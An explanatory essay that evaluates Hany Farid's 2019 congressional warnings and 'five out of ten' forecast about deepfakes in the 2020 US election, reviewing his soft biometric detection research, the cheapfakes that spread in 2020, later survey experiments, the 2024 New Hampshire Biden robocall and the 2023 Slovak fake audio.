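# Hany Farid's 2019 warnings about deepfakes and the 2020 US election

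## What Farid said in 2019, and on what grounds

In 2019 Hany Farid, a computer scientist who works on telling genuine images from forged ones, warned Congress and the press that deepfakes, fake videos made with artificial intelligence, could disrupt the US presidential election of November 2020. Many other people gave the same warning that year, but Farid's is easier to check than most because he gave Congress a number. He was also more cautious than the news coverage. He mostly described what deepfakes could do, which reporters tended to present as a prediction.

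Farid had studied image forensics since the late 1990s, according to a profile that CNN published in April 2019. In 2008 and 2009 he developed PhotoDNA with Microsoft and the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. He explained in the hearing record of the House Science Committee's *Online Imposters and Disinformation* (2020) that the software computes a signature from a known image of child sexual abuse, so that a platform can recognise the image if it is uploaded again. He moved from Dartmouth College to the University of California, Berkeley, in mid-2019. Neuroscience News gave his starting date as 1 July, but some press reports from that spring place him at Dartmouth and others at Berkeley. In his 2019 written statement to Congress, included in the same hearing record, Farid disclosed that he was a paid adviser to Truepic, a company whose technology authenticates pictures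 as they are taken. He also urged the development and deployment of that kind of technology in the statement.

### Deepfakes as they stood in 2019

A deepfake is video, audio or an image made or altered with machine learning so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. According to *Online Imposters and Disinformation* (Lyu, 2019), the word began in late 2017 as the name of a Reddit account that posted pornography with swapped faces. Siwei Lyu, a former student of Farid's who ran a computer vision lab at the University at Albany, testified beside him in September 2019.

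Farid repeatedly warned about two kinds of deepfake. A face-swap deepfake puts one person's face on another person's body in a video. Internet users had by then put Nicolas Cage into many films this way. A lip-sync deepfake alters only the mouth in a real video, to match new audio. In the best-known example, Barack Obama appears to speak words that the comedian Jordan Peele recorded. With a synthetic voice, a forger can make this kind of video without an impressionist.

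A cheapfake is a video that deceives without AI, through techniques such as slowing the footage, cutting it or adding a false caption. In May 2019, an altered clip of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, made her speech sound slurred and drew more than three million views.

Deepfakes also create a danger that people will dismiss genuine evidence as fake. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called the benefit a person gains by doing so the "liar's dividend", and Farid called it plausible deniability. Donald Trump had already dismissed evidence in this way. He apologised in 2016 for his remarks on the "Access Hollywood" tape, but later told people that the tape was doctored.

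### The statements in order

The April profile contains little that counts as a forecast. CNN's reporter wrote that Farid was concerned such videos "could cause harm to citizens or democracies". Farid himself said that "the stakes have gotten really high all of a sudden".

Farid next spoke, probably in May, on a panel that the actors' union SAG-AFTRA held with Adam Schiff, chairman of the House Intelligence Committee. (The Hill's *Experts are studying mannerisms of 2020 candidates* suggests this date because it mentions a remark from April and describes the committee's inquiry as still to come.) The article's strongest line, that Farid worried deepfakes "will be used to sow discord and chaos" in 2020, is the reporter's summary. In the remarks it quotes directly, Farid talked about the detection tools he was building and how few people were doing such work.

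Four news stories followed around 12 June, the day before Schiff's committee held a hearing on deepfakes. In the *Washington Post*, *Top AI researchers race to detect ‘deepfake’ videos* (Harwell, 2019) quoted Farid as saying "We are outgunned". He was comparing the number of researchers who make synthetic video with the number who detect it. At Futurism, *Congress Is Officially Freaking Out About Deepfakes* (Tangermann) used the same quote in a story about severe disruption of the 2020 campaign, which made his complaint about staffing look like a prediction.

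On PBS, Miles O'Brien paraphrased Farid as being "most worried" about deepfakes appearing during the 2020 election. On camera, Farid described a different scenario, in which a fake Trump announces a nuclear strike on North Korea through a hacked Twitter account. "Do I think it's likely? No. But it's not a zero probability," he said. The fourth story, CNN's *The fight to stay ahead of deepfake videos*, updated the April profile. In it, Farid answered the objection that the threat was overblown by saying, in the reporter's paraphrase, that with foreign disinformation campaigns under way and a polarised electorate it took no wild imagination to picture deepfakes in use. He then made a claim about ability, asking himself whether a highly motivated state could make them and answering "Absolutely".

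Farid did not testify at the House Intelligence Committee (2019) hearing on 13 June, although Schiff showed a clip about Farid's research. It was Schiff who urged the platforms to act before "viral deepfakes" had "polluted the 2020 elections".

On 26 September, Farid himself testified on the subject before a subcommittee of the House Science Committee. In his written statement, he described how a lip-sync deepfake with a synthetic voice could show a presidential candidate admitting to a part in a crime, "leading to the disruption of an election". He also gave the examples of a chief executive announcing bad profits and a world leader announcing military action. He gave no year or probability for any of these scenarios. The statement opens with two massacres set off by rumour alone, in Trent in 1475 and in India in 2018, and ends by noting that older, human-made disinformation remained highly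 effective.

Mikie Sherrill, who chaired the subcommittee, then asked how likely it was, on a scale of 1 to 10, that a convincing video deepfake of a candidate for Congress, president or governor would emerge during the 2020 cycle, and why.

"I'm going to save five, to minimize my chances of being wrong," Farid answered, according to the official transcript, where "save" is almost certainly a mishearing of "say". His second reason for not going higher was that traditional disinformation "works really well, and it's easy"; teenagers in Macedonia had produced much of what circulated in 2016. He thought a deepfake of a candidate was coming, but added, "I don't know whether it'll be in 2020, or 2022, or 2024". He said the delay was "largely because the cheap stuff still works", and that it would keep working for a while before deepfakes became the new front.

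He then predicted that a real video would come out and somebody would call it a deepfake, which he thought was "probably more likely to happen before the first real deep fake comes out". He considered this plausible deniability argument in some ways the larger threat. He must have meant the first deepfake in politics, since he had just mentioned that criminals were already using deepfakes for fraud. When Sherrill asked Lyu the same question, Lyu declined to name a figure but called the possibility substantial.

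Five out of ten is roughly even odds, and Farid said he chose it as a hedge. He was rating the chance that a convincing deepfake video of any candidate for Congress, governor or president would emerge, whether or not it fooled many voters or changed a result. Someone who expected deepfakes to overrun the 2020 campaign would hardly have given such a broadly defined event only a five. Neither in the written statement nor in this exchange did Farid give odds that a deepfake would disrupt the election, which was what the headlines were about.

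On 16 October, three weeks after the 1-to-10 question, Farid testified again, at a hearing about the law that shields internet platforms from liability for what users post. His opening statement, in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Fostering a Healthier Internet to Protect Consumers* (2021), lists the disruption of elections among many online harms but does not mention deepfakes. When Representative Doris Matsui asked what platforms should do about election interference, his example was the Pelosi video, a cheapfake that Facebook had left up despite knowing it was fake. "That was not a technological problem, that was a policy problem," he said.

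A much stronger line, "We can swing an election", circulates as part of the 2019 warnings but does not belong with them. It comes from Should This Exist's *The deepfake detective*, a podcast recorded before the pandemic closed the Berkeley campus. Farid refers in it to testifying "late last year", which puts the recording in early 2020. The line ends a hypothetical in which he asks the listener to imagine a fake video of Trump going viral 24 or 48 hours before the vote. Later in the conversation he worries about misuse "either in 2020 or 2024 or whatever", so he was still unsure about the date.

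### The grounds for the warning

Farid first argued that deepfakes were easy to make, because the software was free online and a few hundred images of a person were enough for a face-swap. Lyu showed the September hearing an example. After searching the internet for about 30 minutes, his team found a one-minute YouTube video of Representative Michael Waltz and used it to make Waltz, a former Green Beret, appear to cheer for Navy football in the words and voice of Representative Don Beyer. The work took about eight hours, nearly all of it automatic, on a computer that cost about $3,000. Lyu's lab had written its own software, but he said similar tools were free to download.

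Farid's second ground was that a convincing fake could reach millions of people before anyone had examined it. Facebook took in about a billion uploads a day and YouTube 500 hours of video a minute, and he told the subcommittee that no forensic technique could work at that scale.

Farid also told the *Post* that people working on synthesis outnumbered people working on detection by 100 to 1. At the SAG-AFTRA panel he said between 100 and 1,000 to 1, a range so wide that it suggests an impression rather than a count. He had better evidence that forgers were moving faster. A detection method took his group about a year to develop, he said, and the forgers' technology went through three or four versions in that time. In 2018 Lyu noticed that people in deepfakes hardly blinked, and he published a detector that used this. Within weeks he heard from a forger who had fixed the flaw.

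These are good reasons to think that somebody could make a convincing fake of a candidate and that defenders would struggle to catch it quickly. They are much weaker evidence that anybody would try. Farid could cite the foreign campaigns of 2016 as evidence of motive, but those had been run without deepfakes, and Harwell noted in June that no deepfake had yet caused a political scandal in the United States. Farid recognized this gap and gave it as his reason for stopping at five.

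### The soft biometric model

Farid was also developing a way to detect deepfakes. People move their faces and heads in habitual ways when they talk. Obama, he told CNN, tends to frown and tilt his head down when he delivers bad news, and to tilt it up for good news. A forger who copies someone's face does not automatically reproduce these habits. Farid worked with Shruti Agarwal, a graduate student, and a team at the University of Southern California to turn this observation into what they called a soft biometric model. The model is a statistical profile of how one person's face and head move in speech, and it can be used to test whether a video shows that person. It is "soft" because it cannot pick one person out of seven billion, but it only needs to distinguish a politician from an imitation.

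In *Protecting World Leaders Against Deep Fakes*, Agarwal, Farid and colleagues (2019) built models of Obama, Trump, Hillary Clinton, Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren. They downloaded genuine videos from YouTube and kept the parts where the politician was alone in the picture, talking to a fairly steady camera. This left about twelve and a half hours of Obama and just over two hours of Warren. They then cut the footage of each politician into overlapping ten-second clips.

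For every frame, a free program called OpenFace2 measured the strength of 16 facial movements, such as raising the inner brow or pulling the corner of the lip. The team added the pitch and roll of the head and the width and height of the mouth opening, for a total of 20 features. For each clip, they then calculated the Pearson correlation between every pair of features, which runs from −1 (one rises as the other falls) to +1 (they rise and fall together). The 20 features form 190 pairs, so each clip became a list of 190 numbers.

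The last step was a one-class support vector machine, a classifier that trains only on genuine clips of one person and draws a boundary around them. It labels a new clip real if it falls inside the boundary and fake otherwise, with the distance from the boundary as a measure of confidence. The team left fakes out of the training because forgery methods were changing too fast for any collection to stay representative. A model that had only learned to separate Obama from random people would also have accepted most of the lip-sync fakes, since these still move a lot like Obama.

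The draft that they submitted for review, *Protecting World Leaders Against Deep Fakes* (2019), reports the results mainly as AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen genuine clip scores higher than a randomly chosen fake or impostor, so 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect. For ten-second clips of Obama the main figures were these:

| Test | AUC |
|---|---|
| Lip-sync deepfakes, all 190 correlations | 0.83 |
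| Lip-sync deepfakes, best 29 correlations | 0.95 |
| Average over all fakes and impostors, best 29 | 0.96 |
| Lip-sync deepfakes after heavy compression, best 29 | 0.92 |
| Genuine videos from other occasions, facing the camera | 0.91 |
| Genuine interviews, often looking away from the camera | 0.61 |
| The same interviews, after retraining on such footage | 0.82 |

Lip-sync fakes were the hardest to detect because they leave most of the real face unchanged. Cutting the list to 29 correlations helped a lot, but the team chose those 29 partly by testing them on a tenth of its own fakes, which may make the result look better than it is. The method's resistance to compression was an advantage because social media sites compress nearly everything, and older detectors relied on fine detail that compression destroys. The team also ran a leading neural network detector on the same Obama material,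 and it did no better than chance on lip-sync fakes.

A model trained on Obama's weekly addresses did barely better than chance when Obama sat with an interviewer, paused and looked down. This is worrying because a forger who wanted to show a candidate confessing to something might well choose an unguarded setting, where the model was weakest, over a formal address. The model also needed hours of footage of each person. Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness pointed out that it would not protect local politicians and journalists, and the same must have been true of many of the congressional candidates covered by Sherrill's question.

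In April, Farid told CNN that the tool caught 95 per cent of deepfakes of the people it was trained on and confirmed about 95 per cent of genuine videos. He thought it could reach 99 per cent within six months, in time for some of the primary debates. He hoped to give journalists access to it through a website in December 2019.

The draft's results suggest that even the 95 per cent figure was a best case. With all 190 correlations and a threshold that let 5 per cent of fakes through, the model recognised 96 per cent of genuine Obama segments when the fakes were face-swaps, but 76 per cent when they were lip-syncs. It recognised 60 per cent of genuine ten-second Trump clips when the fakes were face-swaps. The website also missed its December date. In the early 2020 podcast, Farid was still saying "We're going to put it in the hands of journalists". He planned to admit only vetted reporters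 and to keep the code and data private, so that forgers could not practise against them.

The 2019 team had proposed to fix the interview problem by linking how a person moves to what the person is saying. *Watch Those Words* (2021) took up that idea, comparing facial movement word by word. *Protecting President Zelenskyy against Deep Fakes* (2022) built on the 2019 method to protect a single leader in wartime. It still listed the original drawbacks, that the approach was practical only for a few world leaders with hours of video online and that mannerisms learned in one setting might not carry over to another. In 2022 the method was still some way from the general newsroom tool that Farid had hoped to have ready before the first primaries.

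### The claims that can be tested

Farid's statements contain five separate claims, and he did not hold them all with the same confidence.

1. A convincing deepfake of a candidate appears. Farid gave this five out of ten for the 2020 cycle and thought it a matter of time after that.
2. A deepfake disrupts an election or swings a vote. He said repeatedly that this could happen, and attached no odds to it.
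3. Cheap methods remain the main form of disinformation "for a while". He stated this with little hedging.
4. The liar's dividend arrives before the first real political deepfake. He called this "probably more likely".
5. Detection lags behind forgery. He presented this as a fact about 2019, and his proposals to Congress assumed that it would continue unless funders and platforms changed course.

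## The 2020 election: what appeared and what did not

Doctored video reached millions of Americans during the 2020 campaign, some of it from senior politicians and their staff. Hardly any of the doctored video required AI. Researchers and journalists who later reviewed the campaign found no deepfake of a candidate that had fooled a large audience.

### The videos that spread

Two of the best-known fakes went out on the same day, 30 August 2020. Steve Scalise, the second-ranking Republican in the House, tweeted a clip of Joe Biden talking with Ady Barkan, an activist who has the nerve disease ALS and speaks through a computer. Jurecic and Schulz (2020) recount in *Thirty-Six Hours of Cheapfakes* that in the original interview Barkan asked whether they agreed "that we can redirect some of the funding", and Biden said yes. Scalise's version added "for police" to the end of the question, so that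 Biden seemed to back defunding the police.

According to The Hill's *Scalise on altered Biden video*, the extra words came from earlier in the same interview, but Barkan suspected that Scalise's team had found the voice generator he uses and typed them in. Either way, the edit was easy because Barkan's lips do not move when he speaks, so the new audio did not have to match them. Twitter labelled the clip as manipulated media. Scalise took it down and conceded that it "shouldn't have been edited", but he stood by the claim about Biden.

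Dan Scavino, the White House social media director, shared the other clip, in which Biden seems to fall asleep during a live television interview while the anchor tells him to wake up. In the original, from 2011, the anchor was talking to the singer Harry Belafonte. BuzzFeed News traced the fake to Damon Imani, a 28-year-old in Denmark, who had put Biden in Belafonte's place, added snoring and posted the result a day earlier as a parody. Imani's post carried a disclaimer, but the copy Scavino shared did not. That copy drew more than two million views on Twitter. Twitter labelled it and Facebook's fact-checkers marked it false, but Twitter removed it only after a copyright complaint.

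The next day a Trump campaign account posted a three-second clip of Biden saying "You won't be safe in Joe Biden's America". Biden had been quoting his opponents. In September Trump retweeted a clip doctored to make Biden appear to play an anti-police song. PolitiFact rated it false. Another viral video, which had not been doctored, seemed to show Biden wearing a wire on the debate stage. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Meme Warfare* (2021), the "wire" was a crease in his shirt.

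All this fits Farid's statement that the cheap stuff still worked and would go on working for a while.

### The deepfakes that did appear

A few deepfakes of candidates did circulate. President Trump tweeted a video of Biden sticking his tongue out, and Lindsay Gorman of the Alliance for Securing Democracy told NPR in *Where are the deepfakes in this presidential election?* that it was made with deep learning and that she would class it as a deepfake. The video was far milder than the faked confession to a crime that Farid had described to Congress.

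In *Deepfakes were going to change everything. And then they didn't* (2021), the security company Malwarebytes recalled one notable election deepfake, a crude fake of Matt Gaetz, a Florida congressman then running for re-election.

The clip of Biden asleep is harder to classify. VentureBeat called it a deepfake, and TechTarget's *The deepfake 2020 election threat is real, but containable* described it as Biden's face placed over Belafonte's. If Imani did that with machine learning, the clip was a face-swap deepfake with two million views. But Snopes' *Does This Video Show Biden Falling Asleep in an Interview?* (2020) described a mashup of the Belafonte interview with existing footage of Biden, and Jurecic and Schulz counted it as a cheapfake. The cheapfake account is more likely, since pasting in real footage would have been enough to produce the effect.

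Other AI-made material did not impersonate a candidate. The advocacy group RepresentUs released two openly labelled deepfake adverts in which Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong-un tell Americans that they don't need to interfere because the United States is damaging its own democracy. A 64-page dossier on the alleged Chinese business connections of Biden's son Hunter was more deceptive, and Meneses (2021), in *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections*, considers it more important than the tongue video. Its supposed author, Martin Aspen, did not exist, and his photograph was AI-made. The photograph was not a deepfake in the sense used here, because it did not impersonate a real person, but it helped an anonymous smear pass as the work of a named analyst.

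### What the later investigations found

US intelligence agencies reviewed foreign activity around the election. The declassified report, the National Intelligence Council's *Foreign Threats to the 2020 US Federal Elections* (2021), never mentions deepfakes and describes older methods. People linked to Russian intelligence passed allegations about Biden and Ukraine to American officials and media figures. Andriy Derkach, a Ukrainian legislator with such links, released audio recordings four times in 2020 to implicate Biden in corruption. Iranian operatives emailed threats to Democratic voters in the name of the Proud Boys, a far-right group, and circulated a video that purported to demonstrate voter fraud.

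The assessment covers only foreign actors, and the public version omits most of the supporting detail. It is decent evidence that no foreign state ran a sizable deepfake operation, but it provides no evidence about deepfakes made by Americans. It also does not evaluate whether foreign activity changed any votes.

The Election Integrity Partnership, a coalition of four research groups, also tracked domestic falsehoods. It logged suspect claims about voting as "tickets", and 72 per cent of the tickets it processed concerned attempts to delegitimise the election. According to the executive summary of its report *The Long Fuse* (2021), the typical false story was based on a real incident, often involving postal ballots, but added a sinister motive, exaggerated the scale, or gave the wrong date or place. Verified accounts of partisan outlets, influencers and politicians, including Trump, did most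 of the repeat spreading. The stories merged into the claim that the election had been stolen, which drove the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021.

The summary does not mention deepfakes either, but the Partnership was looking for falsehoods about voting, so a fake video of a candidate confessing to something would mostly have fallen outside its scope.

### What other people had forecast

Several people went further than Farid in 2019. Dan Coats, then director of national intelligence, told the Senate in January that adversaries would probably try to use deepfakes in influence campaigns against the United States. Schiff opened his June hearing by describing a "nightmarish" scenario for the coming campaign. At the same hearing Citron (2019), in *Prepared Written Testimony and Statement for the Record*, asked the committee to imagine a deepfake, appearing the night before the 2020 vote,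 of a candidate in a tight race doing something shocking. If it spread widely, she wrote, it "could alter the election's outcome". Like Farid, Citron was describing a possibility, so she is not refuted by the fact that no such deepfake disrupted the election.

Others did make predictions. In late 2019, Benson's *Experts say deepfakes could swing the 2020 election* quoted Ragavan Thurairatnam, co-founder of the AI company Dessa, who saw a "very high likelihood" that somebody would use deepfakes to compromise the election. Representative Yvette Clarke had written that deepfakes "will influence the 2020 election".

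Two of the experts interviewed for Benson's article were doubtful, though its headline does not show it. Tim Hwang, a researcher on AI policy, expected people who wanted to discredit a candidate to keep using cheaper methods, and thought a believable deepfake would probably have to come from a state or someone with similar resources. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, did not think a deepfake would swing the election. About a year before the vote, the security firm Nisos, which had studied the trade in synthetic media, wrote that it did "not anticipate widespread deepfake use in disinformation campaigns" in the near term, explicitly including the 2020 cycle.

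Nisos and Hwang made the most accurate forecasts. Hwang's view would be hard to infer from the headline of an opinion piece he and Clint Watts published in The Washington Post in September 2020, *Deepfakes are coming for American democracy. Here's how we can prepare*. In it, they wrote that full deepfakes "aren't playing a major role" so far.

Like Hwang, Farid expected forgers to stay with cheap methods as long as those worked. But Farid's five out of ten is much higher than the rating Hwang's remarks suggest.

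### Scoring the five out of ten

The Brier score, a standard way to grade a probability forecast, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. If Farid's five meant 50 per cent and no convincing deepfake of a candidate appeared, his score is (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25. The other rows below are for comparison, since no other forecaster gave a number.

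| Forecast | Score if none appeared | Score if one appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 44% | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.01 |

Farid chose five out of ten as a hedge, which amounts to a forecast of 50 per cent. That forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not the event happens, so he could not have scored very well or very badly.

Scores for bolder forecasts depend on what counts as "convincing". Deepfakes of Biden and Gaetz, both candidates, did appear. If a video of a candidate sticking out his tongue counts as convincing, the forecasters who gave 10 and 90 per cent swap scores. Sherrill's question also covered every candidate for Congress, governor and president, well over a thousand people, and nobody checked all the videos of them.

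The meaning of Farid's score of five depends a little on how one reads Sherrill's scale, which ran from 1 to 10. If 1 means impossible and 10 means certain, five is four-ninths of the way up, or about 44 per cent.

Even with those points settled, one election provides very little evidence. If nothing convincing appeared, the 90 per cent forecaster had given that outcome one chance in ten, Farid one in two and the 10 per cent forecaster nine in ten. The result therefore favours Farid over the 90 per cent forecaster by five to one, but favours the 10 per cent forecaster over Farid by only 1.8 to one. Someone who had trusted Farid and the 10 per cent forecaster equally beforehand should now favour the latter by about 64 to 36. Testing whether Farid is good at forecasting would require many of his forecasts at even odds, to see whether about half of them came true.

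### Why so few deepfakes appeared

Farid gave his own explanation to NPR on 1 October 2020, a month before the vote. He compared a deepfake to a bazooka and video splicing to a slingshot, and added, "it turns out the slingshot works". He had already given Sherrill the same reason a year earlier for going no higher than five.

The bazooka comparison assumes that deepfakes do more damage than simpler fakes. Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, tested that assumption in autumn 2020 with two survey experiments on a nationally representative sample of 5,724 Americans. In the first, each person scrolled through an imitation Facebook feed of real stories about the Democratic primary. Most feeds also included one added item, either an ordinary attack advert or a report of an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, presented as a deepfake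 video, fake audio, text or a skit by an impersonator. The other participants saw only the real stories.

The deepfake video deceived 42 per cent of the people who saw it, compared with 44 per cent for the audio and 42 per cent for the text, according to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. These differences were no larger than chance would produce. The video made people like Warren less, but its effect was not significantly larger than that of the audio, the text or even the attack advert.

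In the second experiment, the same people tried to pick out the deepfakes among eight news videos. They did best on the most sensational ones. 89 per cent correctly identified a fake in which Trump announces his resignation, while only 21 per cent correctly classified a dull clip of Hillary Clinton discussing her opponent's tax plan. This suggests that a fake shocking confession would fool few people, although the participants knew they were looking for fakes, unlike voters scrolling through a feed.

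There is little reason to make a deepfake if a headline deceives as many people, but later experiments disagree about whether it does. In *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, Dan (2025) showed fabricated scandals about sex, corruption or prejudice to 2,085 people and found that the fake videos substantially harmed reputations, while text-only fakes did not. A 2021 experiment on more than 3,000 American and Dutch adults, reported by PsyPost, found that deepfakes hurt politicians even when viewers recognised them as fake. Survey experiments also show the item to every participant. David Rand, who worked on a similar comparison of video and text, said in a statement quoted by Gizmodo that video might capture more attention than text in a real feed. The finding by Barari and colleagues supports Farid's explanation but is not conclusive.

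Deepfakes were also still hard to make well. Matt Turek, who ran work on manipulated media at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, told NPR that nobody could yet download an app, give it a script and get a convincing video of a chosen person saying it. Barari and colleagues needed industry partners and a professional actor to make their deepfakes.

In 2020, a technologist named Aditya Jain used free software to make a deepfake of the Supreme Court justice Brett Kavanaugh. It was only his second attempt and took about an hour of work plus a night of training, yet some viewers on Reddit thought it was real. But Jain started from a television sketch in which Matt Damon was already playing Kavanaugh, and he kept Damon's voice. A forger who wanted a candidate to say something new, in the candidate's own voice, had no such footage to start from. The skill required therefore explains the lack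 of good fake confessions better than it explains the lack of face-swaps. That obstacle did not last. For *An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025), a first-year undergraduate quickly made political deepfakes with online tools, and these planted false memories in some viewers.

Meneses puts more weight on the warnings themselves. On this account the alarm of 2018 and 2019 pushed platforms and legislators to act, and their action put forgers off. There was certainly plenty of action:

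- Texas made it a crime in 2019 to create and distribute a deceptive video intended to influence an election.
- California's AB 730, in force from the start of 2020, banned materially deceptive audio or video of a candidate within 60 days of an election if the distributor acted with "actual malice", meaning intent to injure the candidate's reputation or deceive voters. It exempted media that clearly disclosed the fake, and would lapse in 2023.
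- A federal defence act that Trump signed on 20 December 2019 required a report on foreign use of deepfakes, required the government to notify Congress of foreign deepfake campaigns aimed at elections, and set up a prize for detection research.
- Facebook announced in January 2020 that it would remove video edited or synthesised so that an average person would wrongly believe the subject had said certain words.
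- Twitter followed in February with a rule on "synthetic or manipulated media" likely to cause harm, under which it could label posts or remove them.

Paul Barrett of New York University, who had put deepfakes first on a list of disinformation predictions for 2020, also thought the warnings might have deterred forgers by convincing them that others would quickly expose their clips.

Twitter's rule also covered cheapfakes, yet people kept posting them. Scavino received Twitter's first "manipulated media" label in March 2020, for a misleading clip of Biden, and shared the sleeping video in August. When Twitter labelled the three-second clip, the Trump campaign account mocked journalists for being unable to take a joke. Jurecic and Schulz argue that a label could even help people who post such videos by letting them complain of censorship. Deterrence may have worked better on an anonymous forger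 or a foreign agency that did not want to be traced. But Meneses has no testimony from anyone who considered making a deepfake and gave up, and the rules came before a quiet election but did not necessarily cause it.

Deepfakes may also have been made for the election without the public ever hearing of them. Meneses thinks it very likely that platforms' software stopped several before they could spread. That would require effective software, but Facebook and its partners had run a detection contest with a first prize of $500,000 and more than 2,000 teams, and the winning program, announced in June 2020, was only about 65 per cent accurate. This supports Farid's claim that detection lagged behind forgery, and makes it more plausible that some fakes went undetected.

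Any undetected deepfakes are unlikely to have been fakes of Biden or Trump that reached millions, because opponents and reporters would have examined those within hours. David Doermann, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, told NPR that the danger lay in local races, where fewer people would be checking. A deepfake of a minor candidate shared in a few private chats could have left no trace, and it would have counted under a literal reading of Sherrill's question.

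### Genuine video called fake

Farid had also predicted that somebody would call a real video a deepfake, probably before the first real political deepfake came out. This happened in 2020, when Winnie Heartstrong, a Republican who ran unsuccessfully for Congress in Missouri, published a long report claiming that the video of George Floyd's arrest in Minneapolis was staged and that the people in it were digital composites made with deepfake technology. TechTarget described the claim as baseless.

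Whether Heartstrong's claim came before a real political deepfake depends on what counts as one. In the United States it did, since no convincing deepfake of a candidate is on record for that year. Abroad, the order is less clear. President Ali Bongo of Gabon had been out of sight for months when a video of him appeared. Soldiers believed it was fake and attempted a coup in January 2019, but the president later confirmed that it was real. The coup attempt came eight months before Farid made his prediction, so it supports the idea behind the prediction but cannot count as a success for it. Meneses also describes an Italian satirical programme's deepfake of the politician Matteo Renzi, which many viewers took for real, and two deepfake videos of the Indian politician Manoj Tiwari that appeared a day before the Delhi election of February 2020.

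Heartstrong was not caught on the video and had no misconduct to explain away, so this is a weaker case of the plausible deniability Farid had in mind. The second experiment by Barari and colleagues suggests that many people would have believed a politician who disowned a real recording. They showed people genuine leaked footage of Barack Obama hinting to the Russian president at a post-election deal. Half of the Republicans believed it was authentic, but only 20 per cent of the Democrats did. For a genuine clip of Trump urging caution about Covid-19, the figures were 81 per cent of Republicans and 58 per cent of Democrats.

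Citron had pointed out in 2019 that educating the public about deepfakes could make it easier to persuade people that a real recording is fake. If Meneses is right that the warnings helped keep deepfakes out of the 2020 campaign, they may also have made genuine video easier to dismiss.

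## The 2022 and 2024 elections

Farid told Congress that the first convincing deepfake of a candidate might arrive in 2020, 2022 or 2024. He gave odds only for 2020, so there is no probability to score for the two later elections. They are still evidence of whether the events he described began to happen, and whether they did the damage he thought possible.

### The 2022 midterms and the new tools

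No deepfake of a candidate became national news in the midterms of 8 November 2022. The best-known political deepfake that year was a crude video from the war in Ukraine, in which President Volodymyr Zelenskyy seemed to tell his soldiers to surrender. But fewer people were tracking deepfakes in 2022, so one in a minor House race could have gone unrecorded. WIRED's list of AI use in elections covers 2024, and the German Marshall Fund's starts in September 2023.

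The tools improved quickly around the time of the 2022 midterms. Stable Diffusion, a free program that makes pictures from a written description, came out in August 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT three weeks after the midterms, and early in 2023 ElevenLabs opened a service that copies a person's voice from a short recording and reads any text aloud in it. No app in 2020 could turn a script into a convincing video of a chosen person, but by early 2024 apps could turn one into convincing audio of that person's voice. That spring, Farid told student interviewers that voice cloning could already fool the average person online and that video would soon be able to as well (Pan, Bond and colleagues, 2024, *Unmasking Deep Fakes*).

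### The New Hampshire robocall

On 20 January 2024, political consultant Steve Kramer emailed a script to a New Orleans street magician who knew the ElevenLabs software. Kramer sent it at 8:57 a.m. and had two versions of the recording by 10:13 a.m., according to the *Forfeiture Order* (2024) from the FCC, the US communications regulator. Kramer's father paid the magician $150. The magician later said the audio had taken 20 minutes and cost $1 to make, PolitiFact reported.

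The next evening, two days before the state's presidential primary, a calling company placed 9,581 calls to likely Democratic voters. A voice that sounded like Joe Biden's used the word "malarkey" and told them, "It's important that you save your vote for the November election." Voting in the primary does not stop anyone from voting in November. Kramer had also arranged for the calls to display the phone number of a former state Democratic chair, who was leading a write-in campaign for Biden.

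People who received the call began ringing the former chair that evening, and by Monday morning the state attorney general's office had a complaint and the press had the story. Identifying Kramer took a month. He admitted responsibility on 26 February, three days after the magician went public, and said he had wanted to alert people to the dangers of AI. His conduct fits that explanation badly, since he had texted the magician "shhhhhhh" with a link to the news coverage and, according to the magician, asked him to delete their emails. If Kramer was telling the truth, alarm about deepfakes helped prompt the most famous American one.

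The FCC fined Kramer $6 million, charging $1,000 for each of the 3,000 calls it verified and doubling the total because the conduct was so serious. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, settled for $1 million. In June 2025 a state jury acquitted Kramer of 11 counts of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). He had argued that the suppression law did not apply because the primary, which the national party had refused to sanction, was only a straw poll. In November 2025 a federal judge ordered him to pay $7,500 to each of three voters and barred him from repeating the conduct nationwide. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that he was refusing to pay either the voters or the FCC.

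Nobody has shown that the call kept voters at home. The three voters who sued all realised that it was not Biden and still voted, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025). Fortune (2024) reported that Kramer himself pointed to Biden's wide write-in victory. Democrats also cast 121,152 ballots, more than the 88,000 that the secretary of state had predicted, according to AllSides' *Voter turnout for New Hampshire primary exceeds secretary of state prediction* (2024).

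The turnout figures are weak evidence about whether the call kept people at home, because the prediction was off by about 33,000 ballots, more than three times the number of calls. If the recording had persuaded one recipient in twenty not to vote, the loss would have been about 480 votes, or 0.4 per cent of the total, too few to notice in the result. There were too few calls to change the outcome of the primary, but whether the recording deceived some of the people who heard it is unknown.

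### The Slovak audio

Citron and Farid had both imagined a deepfake released in the last days or hours before a vote. Slovakia's parliamentary election of 30 September 2023 came closest to that. Two days beforehand, a recording spread of a fabricated conversation in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss rigging the vote with the journalist Monika Tódová.

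Kőváry Sólymos (2023), in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*, reconstructed how the clip spread. Someone created the video file, a still picture with sound, after 10 a.m. on 28 September. At 12:05 p.m. Štefan Harabin, a pro-Russian former justice minister, forwarded it on Telegram from a private account whose owner remains unidentified. Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, posted it on Facebook at about 3 p.m. Police issued a warning about AI fakes within an hour, and fact-checkers at the news agency AFP debunked the clip shortly before 10 p.m. AFP counted more than 100,000 views.

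The sound was so poor that the makers added subtitles, and an analyst who examined the clip could not determine exactly how they had produced it. On the same day, Russia's foreign intelligence service accused the United States of manipulating the election, but Slovak officials could not prove a connection.

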